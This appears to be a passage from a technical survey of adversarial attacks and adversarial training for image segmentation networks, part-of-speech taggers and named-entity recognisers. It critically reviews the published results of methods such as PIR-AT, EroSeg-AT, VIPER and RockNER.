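DDC-AT has some effect at very small budgets. Under the strongest attack of Matyasko and colleagues at 0.25/255, a DDC-AT model had 67.0% pixel accuracy on PASCAL VOC, compared with 32.4% for an ordinary model. But at 1/255 both were below 3%, and saving the image usually removes changes of less than 0.5/255. Adversarial training of this kind may be more useful against weaker attackers. *SegPAR* tests an attacker that can only query the model and change a few pixels, and reports that this training gave substantial protection on Cityscapes but only a marginal benefit on PASCAL VOC.

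### Half the batch or all of it

Halmosi and Jelasity (2023), in *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, traced the problem to the clean half of the batch. They attacked several PSPNets on Cityscapes with a budget of 0.03. One of their attacks, CIRA+, raises the usual cross-entropy loss and at the same time pushes the backbone's internal features towards a random vector. The last column takes the worst result for each image over a set of attacks that includes these two:

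| Training attack | Share of images attacked | Clean mIoU | PGD, 120 steps | CIRA+, 120 steps | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 74.6% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| DDC-AT | Half | 71.7% | 14.3% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| PGD | Half | 69.0% | 14.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| PGD | All | 42.5% | 11.3% | 13.8% | 10.1% |
| CIRA+ | All | 54.9% | 11.0% | 12.3% | 9.6% |

The half-clean models did slightly better against PGD than the model trained only on PGD-attacked images, despite training on fewer attacked images. But their performance collapsed against CIRA+. Halmosi and Jelasity suspect that half-clean training leads a model to disrupt the gradients PGD uses without making its predictions more stable. This hypothesis fits the warning sign in the DDC-AT results.

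Halmosi and Jelasity call training only on attacked images a "key design decision", and the table supports this. However, they used ready-made half-clean models from Xu and colleagues and trained the others themselves, so the mix of images may not have been the only difference.

Gu and colleagues used their SegPGD attack in training, again with half-clean batches, reasoning that a stronger attack should produce a more robust model. They reported better results than earlier training methods. Halmosi and colleagues later made a cleaner comparison, retraining such models with either half-clean or fully attacked batches and running ten attacks on each at 8/255. On Cityscapes, PSPNet's pixel accuracy under attack was 0.01% after training with half-clean batches and 69.8% after training with fully attacked ones.

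Training on fully attacked batches lowered clean mIoU on Cityscapes to 31.2%, from 59.7% with half-clean batches. Under attack, mIoU fell further, to 20.3%. On PASCAL VOC, clean mIoU with fully attacked batches was only 23.3%. Pixel accuracy was 79.1% on clean images and 46.2% under attack, but about three quarters of the pixels are background. On the other pixels, accuracy was 38.5% on clean images and 9.1% under attack, so the model had mostly learned to recognise background, including under attack.

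### Starting from a robust classifier

Segmentation networks are usually built on an image classifier that someone has already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Adversarial training normally starts from an ordinary classifier, which has no resistance to attack. Croce and colleagues start from a robust one instead, and call the method PIR-AT, for pre-trained ImageNet robust adversarial training. It works as follows:

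1. Take a classifier that has already gone through adversarial training on ImageNet. The ConvNeXt-T they use classifies 49.5% of ImageNet pictures correctly under attack at 4/255, compared with 0.0% for the ordinary version. On clean pictures it scores 72.7%, compared with 80.9%.
2. Use it as the backbone of a segmentation network, and add a decoder with random weights, which turns the backbone's features into class scores for every pixel.
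3. Attack every image in the batch with two or five steps of PGD, using plain cross-entropy and a budget of 4/255.
4. Update the network on the attacked images with their correct label maps, then repeat the last two steps with the next batch.

They also ran the same training from an ordinary classifier, which isolates the effect of the starting point. These are the results for a UPerNet with a ConvNeXt-T backbone on PASCAL VOC, with SEA as the attack. An epoch is one pass through the training images, and "accuracy" means pixel accuracy:

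| Start | Attack steps | Epochs | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, 4/255 | Accuracy, 8/255 | mIoU, clean | mIoU, 4/255 | mIoU, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 93.4% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 77.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 92.9% | 86.7% | 50.2% | 75.9% | 60.8% | 21.0% |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 93.1% | 86.5% | 44.1% | 76.3% | 59.6% | 16.6% |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 91.9% | 86.7% | 65.3% | 73.1% | 59.0% | 28.2% |
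| Robust | 5 | 50 | 92.7% | 88.6% | 71.7% | 75.2% | 64.9% | 34.6% |
| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 92.8% | 88.6% | 71.5% | 75.5% | 64.8% | 35.1% |

With two attack steps and 50 epochs, training from the ordinary start gives 2.6% pixel accuracy at 4/255, while training from the robust start gives 86.7%. The run from the ordinary start also trained only on attacked images, so removing the clean half isn't enough by itself. On ImageNet, the same number of steps and epochs is enough to train a robust classifier from scratch. Croce and colleagues think segmentation needs more because the attack is a harder problem. Two steps probably don't find very damaging perturbations when thousands of pixels have to flip, so the model learns to resist only weak ones.

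With five steps, training for 300 epochs from an ordinary start does as well as training for 50 from a robust one, so the main benefit of the robust classifier on PASCAL VOC is speed. With two steps, 50 epochs from a robust start give slightly better resistance than 300 from an ordinary one, in a sixth of the time. This saving matters because a five-step run takes about six times as long as clean training for the same number of epochs. It doesn't include the time needed to train the robust classifier, but several are free to download.

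Robust training lowers clean accuracy only slightly here. A UPerNet with ordinary training reaches 93.4% pixel accuracy and 77.2% mIoU, and the five-step robust model scores 0.7 and 2.0 points lower. The loss seems to be larger on an older network. A PSPNet with a robust ResNet-50 backbone had a clean mIoU of 68.9%, about eight points below the ordinary PSPNet of Xu and colleagues. It kept 47.7% at 4/255, while DDC-AT on the same architecture kept 0.0%.

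Results on ADE20K are much weaker:

| Model, five attack steps, robust start | Clean mIoU | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPerNet, PASCAL VOC | 75.2% | 64.9% | 34.6% | 5.5% |
| UPerNet, ADE20K | 31.7% | 17.2% | 4.9% | 0.4% |
| Segmenter, ADE20K | 28.7% | 14.9% | 5.3% | 1.1% |

At the attack budget used in training, the UPerNet model keeps 86% of its clean mIoU on PASCAL VOC but only 54% on ADE20K. One likely reason is that ADE20K has 151 classes, counting background, and PASCAL VOC has 21, so a pixel on ADE20K can be mistaken for more similar classes. Robust training also lowers clean performance more on ADE20K. A two-step model from an ordinary start, which had almost no resistance, scored 36.4% on clean images, nearly five points more than the robust UPerNet. The robust start still helps on ADE20K, giving 56.2% pixel accuracy at 4/255 after 32 epochs, compared with 52.2%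 after 128 epochs from an ordinary start.

These experiments are good evidence that robustness transfers from classifying whole images to labelling pixels, at least as a starting point for further training. Croce and colleagues kept training on attacked images throughout, so the experiments don't show that robustness transfers without that training. Fine-tuning a robust backbone on clean images only might remove its resistance.

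The ten attacks of Halmosi and colleagues erased small objects from the PIR-AT model's predictions on PASCAL VOC, but the model protected large objects better. Its pixel accuracy under these attacks, excluding the background, was still 53.0%, compared with 9.1% for the PSPNet trained only on SegPGD-attacked images.

### Stronger attacks inside the training loop

Croce and colleagues tried their stronger attack losses in adversarial training but saw no improvement over cross-entropy, even though plain cross-entropy makes a poor attack on segmentation.

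Their explanation is that an attacker wants to ignore the pixels the model already gets wrong, but the model has to learn from those pixels during training. If the training update used the masked loss, it would not correct the model's mistakes.

Such losses make bad training objectives for this reason, but the attack inside the training loop could still use an improved loss while the update uses cross-entropy, as in Gu and colleagues' training. The evidence on whether that helps is mixed. With fully attacked batches on Cityscapes, Halmosi and colleagues found that a PSPNet trained with SegPGD kept 69.8% pixel accuracy and 20.3% mIoU under their ten attacks, compared with 51.5% and 16.4% for one trained with PGD. *FSPGD* reports that training on its own attack gave mIoU scores at least as high as training on other attacks.

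Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, published a new attack for this purpose in January 2026. It is called EroSeg, and the training method built on it EroSeg-AT. The attack starts with pixels that the model labels correctly but with a confidence below 0.8, which tend to lie near object boundaries or in complicated textures. It then raises the confidence threshold at each step $t$:

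$$\tau_t=1-(1-\tau_0)\,e^{-\beta t},\qquad \tau_0=0.8,\;\beta=0.8$$

The threshold is 0.91 after one step, 0.96 after two and 0.98 after three, so the attack soon includes nearly all the correctly labelled pixels. The loss gives object pixels a weight of 0.7 and background pixels 0.3. Flipping the doubtful pixels first is meant to remove the support they give to confident ones, on the assumption that a model uses neighbouring pixels to correct its labels. TsallisPGD works in roughly the opposite order.

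Song and colleagues trained DeepLabV3 and PSPNet models with five different attacks. These are the mIoU scores for DeepLabV3 when the training attack took seven steps, with a budget of 8/255. RP-PGD is an earlier attack that concentrates on object regions and boundaries:

| Training attack | VOC, clean | VOC, PGD 10 steps | VOC, PGD 20 steps | Cityscapes, clean | Cityscapes, PGD 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
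| None | 76.2% | 8.6% | 5.5% | 60.1% | 1.5% |
| PGD | 65.8% | 38.0% | 25.1% | 46.7% | 21.9% |
| SegPGD | 67.9% | 36.9% | 24.6% | 45.0% | 20.0% |
| CosPGD | 66.1% | 37.2% | 25.1% | 46.3% | 23.4% |
| RP-PGD | 69.3% | 39.1% | 26.0% | 50.5% | 24.6% |
| EroSeg | 71.5% | 39.9% | 26.6% | 50.9% | 25.4% |

EroSeg-AT has the best score in every column among the adversarially trained models, but its lead under attack is small. Song and colleagues report that it averages 34.0% over both networks, both datasets and three test attacks, compared with a mean of 31.5% for the four rival methods. Its lead over RP-PGD, which averages 32.7%, is 1.3 points. The improvement on clean images is larger, at least over PGD. SegPGD and CosPGD did no better than plain PGD on PASCAL VOC, which agrees with Croce and colleagues' experience.

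Song and colleagues didn't test these models against SEA or anything close to it. Their strongest gradient attack was 20 steps of PGD on plain cross-entropy, and their third test used an older attack designed for image classifiers. On PASCAL VOC, going from 10 to 20 steps cut the EroSeg-AT model's mIoU from 39.9% to 26.6%, so the attack was clearly still making progress when it stopped. Training also combines the losses on clean and attacked images, much like the half-clean batches that left earlier models with no real resistance. EroSeg-AT may be more robust than those models, but we can't conclude that from its published scores.

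### The strongest models so far

In May 2026, Matyasko and colleagues still used the PIR-AT models as the strongest robust models for PASCAL VOC and ADE20K. They left adversarial training with their own attack to future work. Other recent defences, such as the one by Long, Xu and colleagues that adapts 512 values in SAM, have more limited goals or weaker tests.

Matyasko and colleagues took a DDC-AT model as the strongest for Cityscapes, but its pixel accuracy fell to 4.1% under attacks of size 1/255. The models that Halmosi and colleagues trained only on attacked images are far more robust, with up to 69.8% at 8/255, but they label clean images poorly. No one seems to have published a Cityscapes model that does well on both clean images and strong attacks. PIR-AT is an obvious method to try, since Croce and colleagues tested it only on PASCAL VOC and ADE20K. They also list methods that have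 made image classifiers more robust but that they didn't try on segmentation, including extra unlabelled or synthetic training images and adversarial changes to the model's weights during training.

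## Part-of-speech taggers under attack and under adversarial training

The image attacks described so far don't change the correct labels, except where a patch hides part of the scene, so the attacker can compare the model's output with the original label map at every step. Editing a sentence may change its correct tags, so the attacker often can't compare a tagger's output with the original ones.

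### When the correct tags change

Changing one letter turns the first of these sentences into the second:

| Sentence | The | company | plans | changes / changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company plans changes | determiner | noun | verb | noun |
| The company plans changed | determiner | noun | noun | verb |

Two of the correct tags have changed, including one for a word the attacker didn't touch. An attacker who checks the tagger's output against the old tags will count two errors if the tagger gets the second sentence entirely right, and none if it keeps the old tags, two of which are now wrong.

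Another problem with iterated attacks is that computing the loss requires the correct tags, which may no longer be available after the first edit. Han and colleagues argue that this rules out more than one gradient step.

An attack can even change the number of tags. In an example from *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), replacing one web address with a full stop changed the number by five. That attack targeted a text classifier, so the tags didn't affect its success, but if it had targeted a tagger, the two outputs couldn't have been compared word by word.

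An attacker can keep the correct tags unchanged by keeping every word recognisable, as in a misspelling. Against an entity recogniser, the attacker can also swap one name for another of the same type. Han and colleagues instead allow any rewrite and estimate the new correct tags.

### Two taggers in place of the truth

Their target, tagger A, is a neural tagger with a CRF on top. Taggers B and C, the references, are the Stanford tagger and Senna, two older systems with different designs. The attack itself is a generator, a neural network that reads a sentence and writes another. Han and colleagues train it as follows:

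1. The generator learns to restore sentences in which some words have been masked, so that it starts out writing text close to its input.
2. It rewrites a sentence from the training set, and all three taggers label the result.
3. The rewrite earns a reward if A disagrees with B and C while B and C agree with each other. It also earns rewards for fluency and for keeping the original meaning.
4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm called REINFORCE makes rewrites with high rewards more likely. Steps 2 to 4 then repeat.

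Training requires only A's output, so this is a black-box attack. Once trained, the generator rewrites new sentences without consulting A at all.

For a rewrite $\hat{\mathbf x}$, let $\mathbf y^A$, $\mathbf y^B$ and $\mathbf y^C$ be the three taggers' outputs. The reward for misleading A is

$$s_p(\hat{\mathbf x})=-f(\mathbf y^A,\mathbf y^B)-f(\mathbf y^A,\mathbf y^C)+f(\mathbf y^B,\mathbf y^C)$$

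Han and colleagues describe $f$ as measuring the difference between two outputs, but the signs in the reward only make sense if $f$ measures agreement. Suppose $f$ is the share of words that two taggers tag the same way. If all three taggers agree on "The company plans changed", the reward is −1 − 1 + 1 = −1. If B and C are right and A gets two of the four words wrong, the reward is −0.5 − 0.5 + 1 = 0.

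The reward is also 0 if all three taggers disagree on every word, the same as when A alone gets half the words wrong. This partly pushes the generator towards strange sentences, where B and C are least reliable as a check on A.

The full reward is

$$s=\alpha s_p+\beta s_f+\gamma s_m$$

with $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0.001$ and $\gamma=30$ for tagging. The fluency term $s_f$ is minus the rewrite's perplexity, which measures how surprising the language model GPT-2 finds the text. The meaning term $s_m$ is BERTScore, a similarity score computed from a language model's embeddings. With these weights, a drop of 0.05 in BERTScore costs 1.5, while $s_p$ can only range from −1 to 1 if $f$ is a share. A rise of 100 in perplexity costs just 0.1.

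In one published example, the generator turns "Stocks kept falling" into "But stocks went falling", and A tags "But" as a proper noun. In another, "Market crumbled" becomes "The market went", and A tags "The" as a proper noun. These are clear errors on very common words. However, the rewrites are not quite normal English, and each starts with a new word that has no tag from the original sentence.

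### What the error rates mean

Han and colleagues compare the generator with a baseline that takes one gradient step on the word embeddings and then substitutes the nearest real words. They use newspaper text from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of hand-tagged English. For the human judgements, volunteers with linguistic training checked 50 attacked sentences:

| Measure | Original sentences | Word-swap baseline | Generator |
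|---|---|---|---|
| Words wrong, B as truth | 1.9% | 3.8% | 9.2% |
| Words wrong, C as truth | 2.1% | 4.2% | 7.3% |
| Words wrong, B and C combined | 3.2% | 6.5% | 14.5% |
| Words wrong, human judges | – | 1.8% | 8.1% |
| Sentences with an error, B as truth | 30.6% | 55.6% | 78.1% |
| Sentences with an error, C as truth | 35.5% | 57.5% | 73.3% |
| Sentences with an error, B and C combined | 45.7% | 71.6% | 89.0% |
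| Sentences with an error, human judges | – | 16% | 52% |

By the combined measure, the attack raises the share of wrong words from 3.2% to 14.5% and the share of sentences with an error from 45.7% to 89.0%. The human judges found errors in only 8.1% of words and 52% of sentences. With 26 of 50 sentences wrong, the true rate probably lies between 38% and 66%, so chance can't explain the gap between 52% and 89.0%.

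The gap may be partly due to how Han and colleagues computed the combined figure. They say they discarded sentences on which B and C disagree and treated the agreed tags as the truth, but their numbers don't fit this description. Where B and C disagree, A must differ from at least one of them. If A also differed from the agreed tags in 45.7% of the remaining original sentences, its separate error rates against B and C would have to add up to at least 91%, but they add up to only 66%.

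The figures would fit if A were counted as wrong whenever it differed from either reference, which would attribute B's or C's errors to A. The error rates for their parser have the same inconsistency.

Even full agreement between B and C would be weak evidence. Measured against the treebank's tags on the original sentences, A is wrong on about 2.5% of words, and B and C are each wrong on about 2.7%, according to the published accuracies that Yasunaga and colleagues list. But A differs from B, and from C, on only about 2% of words, so A and each of the other two must both be wrong on at least 1.5% of words. That is more than half of A's errors, and comparing A with B or C would miss most of those errors.

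Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the treebank. *A Flexible POS tagger Using an Automatically Acquired Language Model* reports that its Wall Street Journal text contains mistagged words, such as participles that annotators sometimes tagged as verbs and sometimes as adjectives in the same construction. A tagger's correct answer can therefore be counted as an error.

The original sentences also have no human-judged error rate, so we can't say how much of the 8.1% is due to the attack. The judges found fewer mistagged words in the baseline's attacked sentences (1.8%) than the treebank's tags imply for untouched text. Either the judges accepted some tags that differ from the treebank's, or the word-swap attack barely worked.

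According to human judges, the generator causes 4.5 times as many word errors as the baseline, compared with 2.2 times according to the combined automatic measure. The automatic measure overstates how often each attack succeeds, and does so more for the baseline.

Perplexity was also a poor guide to fluency. The generator's sentences had a perplexity of 143, lower than the originals' 156 and far lower than the baseline's 354. Yet the judges rated the two attacks about equally fluent, at 3.88 and 3.98 out of 5. In the parsing experiment, original sentences scored 4.64. The generator was trained to lower perplexity, and evidently learned to do so without writing more natural English.

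Han and colleagues compared different choices of reference models only for parsing. When both references had the same design as the target, human judges found 11.4% of words wrong, compared with 18.3% when all three models had different designs. Similar models tend to make the same mistakes, so the generator has little disagreement to exploit.

### Look-alike letters

Attacks on spelling mostly leave the correct tags unchanged, because readers can still recognize the words. In *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019) replaced letters with similar-looking characters, turning "plans" into "plâńs", for example. Their attack, VIPER, needs no access to the model and replaces each character with probability $p$, choosing at random among up to 20 look-alikes.

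At $p=0.4$, a five-letter word stays unchanged only about 8% of the time ($0.6^5$), so the attack alters nearly every longer word. Six volunteers who retyped altered sentences still recovered at least 93% of the characters, even when the attack had changed 80% of them.

Eger and colleagues tested a neural tagger, the Stanford tagger and Marmot, which relies on hand-designed features. All three dropped below 60% of their clean accuracy at $p=0.4$. Adding a fixed accent to each letter, which hardly affects human readers, lowered accuracy almost exactly as much as a harder version with varied symbols. The neural tagger had no information about what characters look like. In its learned embeddings, the nearest neighbours of "A" were mostly unrelated Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters.

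Eger and colleagues tried four defences:

- **Adversarial training** replaces 20% of the characters in the training text with look-alikes. At $p=0.5$, it recovered about 12 points of tagging accuracy, measured as a percentage of the clean score.
- **Visual embeddings** represent each character by the 576 grey values of a 24-by-24-pixel picture of it. Alone, they made tagging slightly worse.
- **The two together** recovered about 20 points.
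- **Rule-based recovery** replaces each unusual character with the ordinary one that looks most like it. It undid the accents almost completely, but did less well than the combined defence against the harder symbols.

Training with random characters also helped, though less than training with look-alike characters. This suggests that part of the benefit comes from learning to handle damaged words of any kind.

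VIPER replaces characters without using information about the tagger, so these results give only an upper limit on accuracy under attack. An attacker who knew the rule-based defence could pick symbols that it restores to the wrong letter. The harder set already includes the Cyrillic "и" as a stand-in for "i", although it looks more like a reversed "N". Eger and colleagues did not attack with the picture-based neighbours that their defences use, because they considered this unrealistic. In image research, defences often failed once attackers took them into account.

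### Training against one attack or many

Eger and Benz (2020), in *From Hero to Zéroe*, tested RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, as a tagger under nine kinds of spelling attack. Its clean accuracy was about 97%, and always guessing the most common tag gives about 16%. At the highest level, the attacks target 80% of words:

| Attack | No defence | Trained on the same attack | Trained on the other attacks |
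|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols inserted into words | 18.2% | 81.0% | 19.4% |
| Look-alike letters | 22.4% | 31.4% | 25.0% |
| All letters shuffled | 40.5% | 62.3% | 45.7% |
| Neighbouring keys typed | 41.0% | 63.0% | 46.5% |
| Vowels removed | 44.7% | 86.1% | 48.7% |
| Natural misspellings | 50.1% | 66.8% | 56.8% |
| Inner letters shuffled | 68.0% | 86.2% | 73.7% |
| Last letter removed | 75.1% | 93.0% | 79.4% |
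| Sound-alike spellings | 89.0% | 94.4% | 87.7% |

Training a tagger on the attack it will face can restore most of the lost accuracy, but a defender rarely knows which attack to expect. Training on the other eight attacks adds only a few points. It makes almost no difference against inserted symbols, presumably because no other attack breaks words up in the same way. Look-alike letters are hard to defend against even with training on the same attack, perhaps because each letter has 20 possible replacements.

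Some edits may change the correct tags. Eger and Benz left out a tenth attack, which joins neighbouring words, because a joined word has no proper tag. But removing the last letter turns both "they" and "then" into "the", which a tagger could reasonably label a determiner.

*Language Modelling with Pixels* (2022) introduced PIXEL, a model that has no vocabulary and reads each sentence as an image. When characters were replaced with look-alikes, PIXEL's tagging accuracy stayed above 92%, while that of BERT, an ordinary language model, fell to 38%. Both models had seen such attacks while being trained to tag, so the test doesn't measure robustness to unfamiliar attacks. Other spelling attacks had little effect on either tagger.

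Resistance to natural variation shows a similar pattern. In *Evaluating Pixel Language Models on Non-Standardized Languages*, Muñoz-Ortiz, Blaschke and Plank (2024) found that pixel models trained on standard German were better than ordinary models at tagging dialects, but not at tagging standard German.

Reading text as pixels may also expose a tagger to the gradient attacks used on images. *MIXAR* (2026) raises this concern about pixel-based language models but tests it with look-alike letters, which such models handle relatively well. An attacker who could alter the rendered image directly might do much better.

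### Adversarial training on embeddings

Yasunaga and colleagues avoid choosing any particular edit. They join the embeddings of all the words and characters in a sentence into one long vector $s$ and move it in the direction that raises the loss fastest:

$$\eta=\epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2},\qquad g=\nabla_s L(\hat\theta,s,y)$$

Here $\hat\theta$ holds the model's current parameters and $y$ the correct tags. Unlike the fast gradient sign method, this limits the length of the whole perturbation and not the change to each value. Training then gives equal weight to the clean and the moved version:

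$$\tilde L=\tfrac12\,L(\theta,s,y)+\tfrac12\,L(\theta,s+\eta,y)$$

Training could make the model's embeddings so large that the perturbation has little effect. To prevent this, Yasunaga and colleagues rescale every entry to mean 0 and variance 1. They set $\epsilon=\alpha\sqrt D$, where $D$ is the number of entries in $s$, so $\alpha$ is the size of the perturbation relative to the embeddings. For the Penn Treebank they used $\alpha=0.01$.

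This perturbation is tiny compared with a real edit. For a sentence of 20 five-letter words, with 100 numbers for each word and 30 for each character, $D$ is 5,000 and $\epsilon$ is about 0.7. Two random word vectors are typically about 14 apart ($\sqrt{200}$), so even if the whole perturbation were applied to one word, it would move that word only 5% of the way to another.

On the Penn Treebank, adversarial training raised accuracy from 97.54% to 97.58%, which is about 50 more words tagged correctly in a test set of 130,000. It also raised accuracy in all 27 languages of a multilingual collection, by 0.25 points on average. The gain was largest in Finnish, at 0.86 points, and averaged 0.35 points in languages with little training data. In those languages, the perturbations seem to help mainly by limiting overfitting. In Romanian, the ordinary tagger's loss on held-out text began to rise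 after 1,000 training steps, while the adversarially trained tagger kept improving until 2,500.

The gains varied with word frequency. For English words that appear 1 to 10 times in the training text, accuracy rose from 95.36% to 95.52%. For words that never appear there, it fell from 92.25% to 92.01%, a difference of about eight words out of 3,240. Accuracy on the neighbours of unseen words rose from 97.76% to 98.06%, so the tagger seems to have become less easily confused by an unfamiliar word nearby. The share of English sentences tagged entirely correctly rose from 59.1% to 59.6%.

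The same training improved entity F1 on a standard English benchmark from 91.22% to 91.56%. Yasunaga and colleagues ran all these tests on unaltered text, so their results show that the method makes taggers slightly more accurate but not whether it helps them resist attacks. They also didn't compare it with random perturbations of the same size, which might have brought some of the same benefit.

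Han and colleagues retrained their tagger on 1,000 extra sentences from the generator, and its accuracy on ordinary text rose from 97.55% to 97.68%. They didn't report how well the retrained tagger resisted a new attack, but they did for the parser. Human judges found errors in 72% of attacked sentences before retraining and 70% after, a difference of one sentence in a sample of 50.

Some of the gain in accuracy may come from more training data. When Han and colleagues gave the parser ordinary newspaper sentences labelled by the references, its accuracy rose by up to 0.09 points, compared with 0.21 points with the generated sentences. They report no such comparison for the tagger.

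### Few recent attacks on taggers

Few attacks published since 2023 report tagging accuracy. In the clearest of these, *Another Dead End for Morphological Tags?*, Muñoz-Ortiz and Vilares (2023) made at most one typing error per word in text from 14 languages. Each error dropped, added or swapped characters, or replaced a character with one from a neighbouring key. They altered only content words, such as nouns and verbs, because a typo can make a short function word unrecognisable.

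In Muñoz-Ortiz and Vilares's experiments, putting an error in every content word lowered average accuracy from 89.8% to 77.3% on coarse tags and from 87.8% to 70.9% on the more detailed tags specific to each language. The decline was almost perfectly steady, at a little over one point on coarse tags for every extra 10% of content words altered. The taggers were small neural networks, and none were based on BERT.

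They also measured how the attack affected software that depends on the tags. One parser that used coarse tags fell from 77.4% to 59.2% in labelled attachment score, the share of words linked to the right word with the right relation. The same parser still scored 72.5% on the altered sentences when it was given tags from the unaltered text, so most of the damage came from tagging errors. A version of the parser that used no tags fell only from 79.4% to 70.6%, so under heavy attack the parser did better without a tagger.

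There is less recent work on adversarial attacks against taggers than titles can suggest. *Evaluating Text Classification Robustness to Part-of-Speech Adversarial Examples* (2024) attacks classifiers, not taggers. *Bringing Emerging Architectures to Sequence Labeling in NLP* (2025) includes an "adversarial tagger", but the adversary is a second network trained to distinguish predicted label sequences from real ones, and the method leaves the input unchanged.

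Research on altered spelling has continued with large language models, but mostly on tasks other than tagging. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025), the mildest of four levels of typos cut the accuracy of Qwen3-30B on school mathematics problems from 94% to 48% with its reasoning mode switched off. Misreading a single number could cause a wrong answer, so we can infer little from this result about how well such a model would tag the same text.

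## Named-entity recognition under attack and how it is defended

An attacker can edit text more freely against an entity recogniser than against a part-of-speech tagger. Most words aren't part of a name, so their correct tag is O (outside) and stays O unless the replacement is itself a name. The attacker can also swap a name for another of the same type, such as "Bari" for "Turin".

When an attacker replaces a name with one that wasn't in the model's training data, the model has to rely on the surrounding words, but it can still use the name if the attacker changes only those words.

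Either edit can make the model miss an entity, give it the wrong type or get its boundary wrong. In *A Multilingual Evaluation of NER Robustness to Adversarial Inputs*, Srinivasan and Vajjala (2023) replaced the surname "Nicol" with "Major", and a recogniser missed the person. When they changed "Syria" to "Hyderabad" in a sentence about a football match, another recogniser labelled it an organisation instead of a location. *Breaking BERT* (Dirkson, Verberne and Kraaij, 2021) illustrates a boundary error with the sentence "The Republic of China bought flowers". When "bought" is changed to "purchased", the model labels only "China" as a location. A wrong type or boundary lowers F1 more than a miss does, because it also adds a false entity.

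### How RockNER changes names and context

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *RockNER*, rewrote the English test sentences of OntoNotes, a large collection of text with hand-labelled entities. They built a dictionary of replacement names as follows:

1. A program called BLINK links each name in the test set to its entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts. "Beijing" becomes entry Q956.
2. A query looks up the detailed class of that entry, which for Beijing is "big city".
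3. Another query collects other members of the class, such as "Bari".
4. The researchers give each new name to the recognisers under test, with no other words around it, and keep it only if they get it wrong.

Replacements for people's names combine random first, middle and last names. The dictionary has 279,290 replacements for 7,433 original names. Each name in the test set is then replaced with a random one from the same detailed class. This keeps the tags correct more reliably than matching broad types would, because a city is replaced with another city and not with a mountain.

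To change the context, the attack masks up to three nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs in a sentence and fills the gaps with words that BERT ranks between 100th and 200th, which should fit the grammar but be less expected. It produces several versions of each sentence this way and picks one that lowers the performance of BLSTM-CRF, a small network with a CRF on top and the weakest of the six recognisers tested.

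They measured these entity F1 scores:

| Recogniser | Original | Names changed | Context changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLSTM-CRF | 84.6% | 40.5% | 77.3% | 32.4% |
| spaCy | 87.3% | 43.9% | 81.8% | 40.1% |
| Stanza | 87.9% | 56.1% | 83.0% | 51.7% |
| BERT-CRF | 90.6% | 59.2% | 85.8% | 54.6% |
| Flair | 90.7% | 59.6% | 86.1% | 55.3% |
| RoBERTa-CRF | 92.4% | 63.4% | 87.2% | 58.5% |

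Pretraining on large amounts of text helps with new names but hardly at all with new contexts. BLSTM-CRF, which learned only from OntoNotes, lost 52% of its F1 when the names changed, and RoBERTa-CRF lost 31%. When the context changed, BLSTM-CRF lost 9% and RoBERTa-CRF lost 6%.

### Do recognisers memorise names?

Lin and colleagues conclude that recognisers tend to memorise names instead of reasoning from context. The attack did make the test names less familiar, cutting the share of their words that also appear in names in the training text from 68% to 31%.

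But the 29-point drop doesn't measure how well RoBERTa-CRF would do on a typical unfamiliar name. In the fourth step, the researchers kept only names that the recognisers got wrong in isolation, which removed the new names that were easy to recognise.

The filter also provides some evidence against the conclusion. RoBERTa-CRF still gave 62.6% of the replaced names the right boundary and type. If it had mislabelled those names when given them alone, the surrounding sentence must have helped. This suggests that the model isn't simply looking names up, but it doesn't show how much the model relies on context, because a bare name is an odd input for a model trained on sentences.

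The two attacks also differ in strength. The first replaces 93% of all names, while the second changes about two words per sentence, chosen for their effect on BLSTM-CRF rather than on the model being tested. A smaller drop under the second attack therefore doesn't show that context matters less. The two attacks caused the model to make errors on almost entirely different entities, so each seems to expose a different weakness.

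Lin and colleagues also broke down RoBERTa-CRF's errors:

| Result | Replaced names | Names left unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Right type and boundary | 62.6% | 86.4% |
| Right type, wrong boundary | 9.3% | 1.8% |
| Wrong type, right boundary | 14.3% | 4.5% |
| Both wrong | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| Missed | 10.8% | 7.1% |

The table compares different names, not the same names before and after the attack. The paper describes it as a comparison between the original and attacked test sets, but the model's recall on the original set was 91.8%, not 86.4%, and the second column fits the 494 names that the attack left unchanged instead. Wrong types were still clearly a bigger problem than missed entities. The largest increase was in confusion between countries or cities and other places, such as mountains and lakes.

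### Unfamiliar text without selection

Srinivasan and Vajjala made similar changes without filtering out the names that models recognise. They either shuffled names of the same type around the test set or used a program to generate new names for people and places. To change the context, they had a language model replace up to three random words outside the names. These are the F1 scores of transformer models, trained on news text for English and German and on a mixture of web text for Hindi:

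| Change | English | German | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 83% | 62% |
| Names shuffled | 87% | 80% | 55% |
| Names generated | 84% | 81% | 61% |
| Context changed | 84% | 78% | 52% |
| Context changed and names shuffled | 82% | 75% | 48% |

Here, changing the context hurt performance at least as much as either method of changing the names. On English social-media text, the two name changes raised F1 from 60% to 63% and 64%. This contrast suggests that RockNER's large drop depends heavily on which names its researchers kept.

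These smaller drops may still overstate the models' errors, because the broad entity types make some of the labels questionable. For example, shuffling turned "told Reuters" into "told Watford", with "Watford" keeping its organisation tag, presumably from a sentence about the football club. A recogniser that labels it a place is arguably right. For the English model in the table, changing both names and context lowered F1 by 9 points under exact scoring but by only 3 when just the boundaries had to be right, so most of the drop came from disagreements about type.

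### Searching for the most harmful edit

Both of these tests measure how well recognisers handle unfamiliar text, although RockNER makes that text deliberately difficult. Neither searches for the worst edit to each sentence. An attacker who can query the target model may try many edits and keep the most harmful one, which usually gives a much higher failure rate for the same model.

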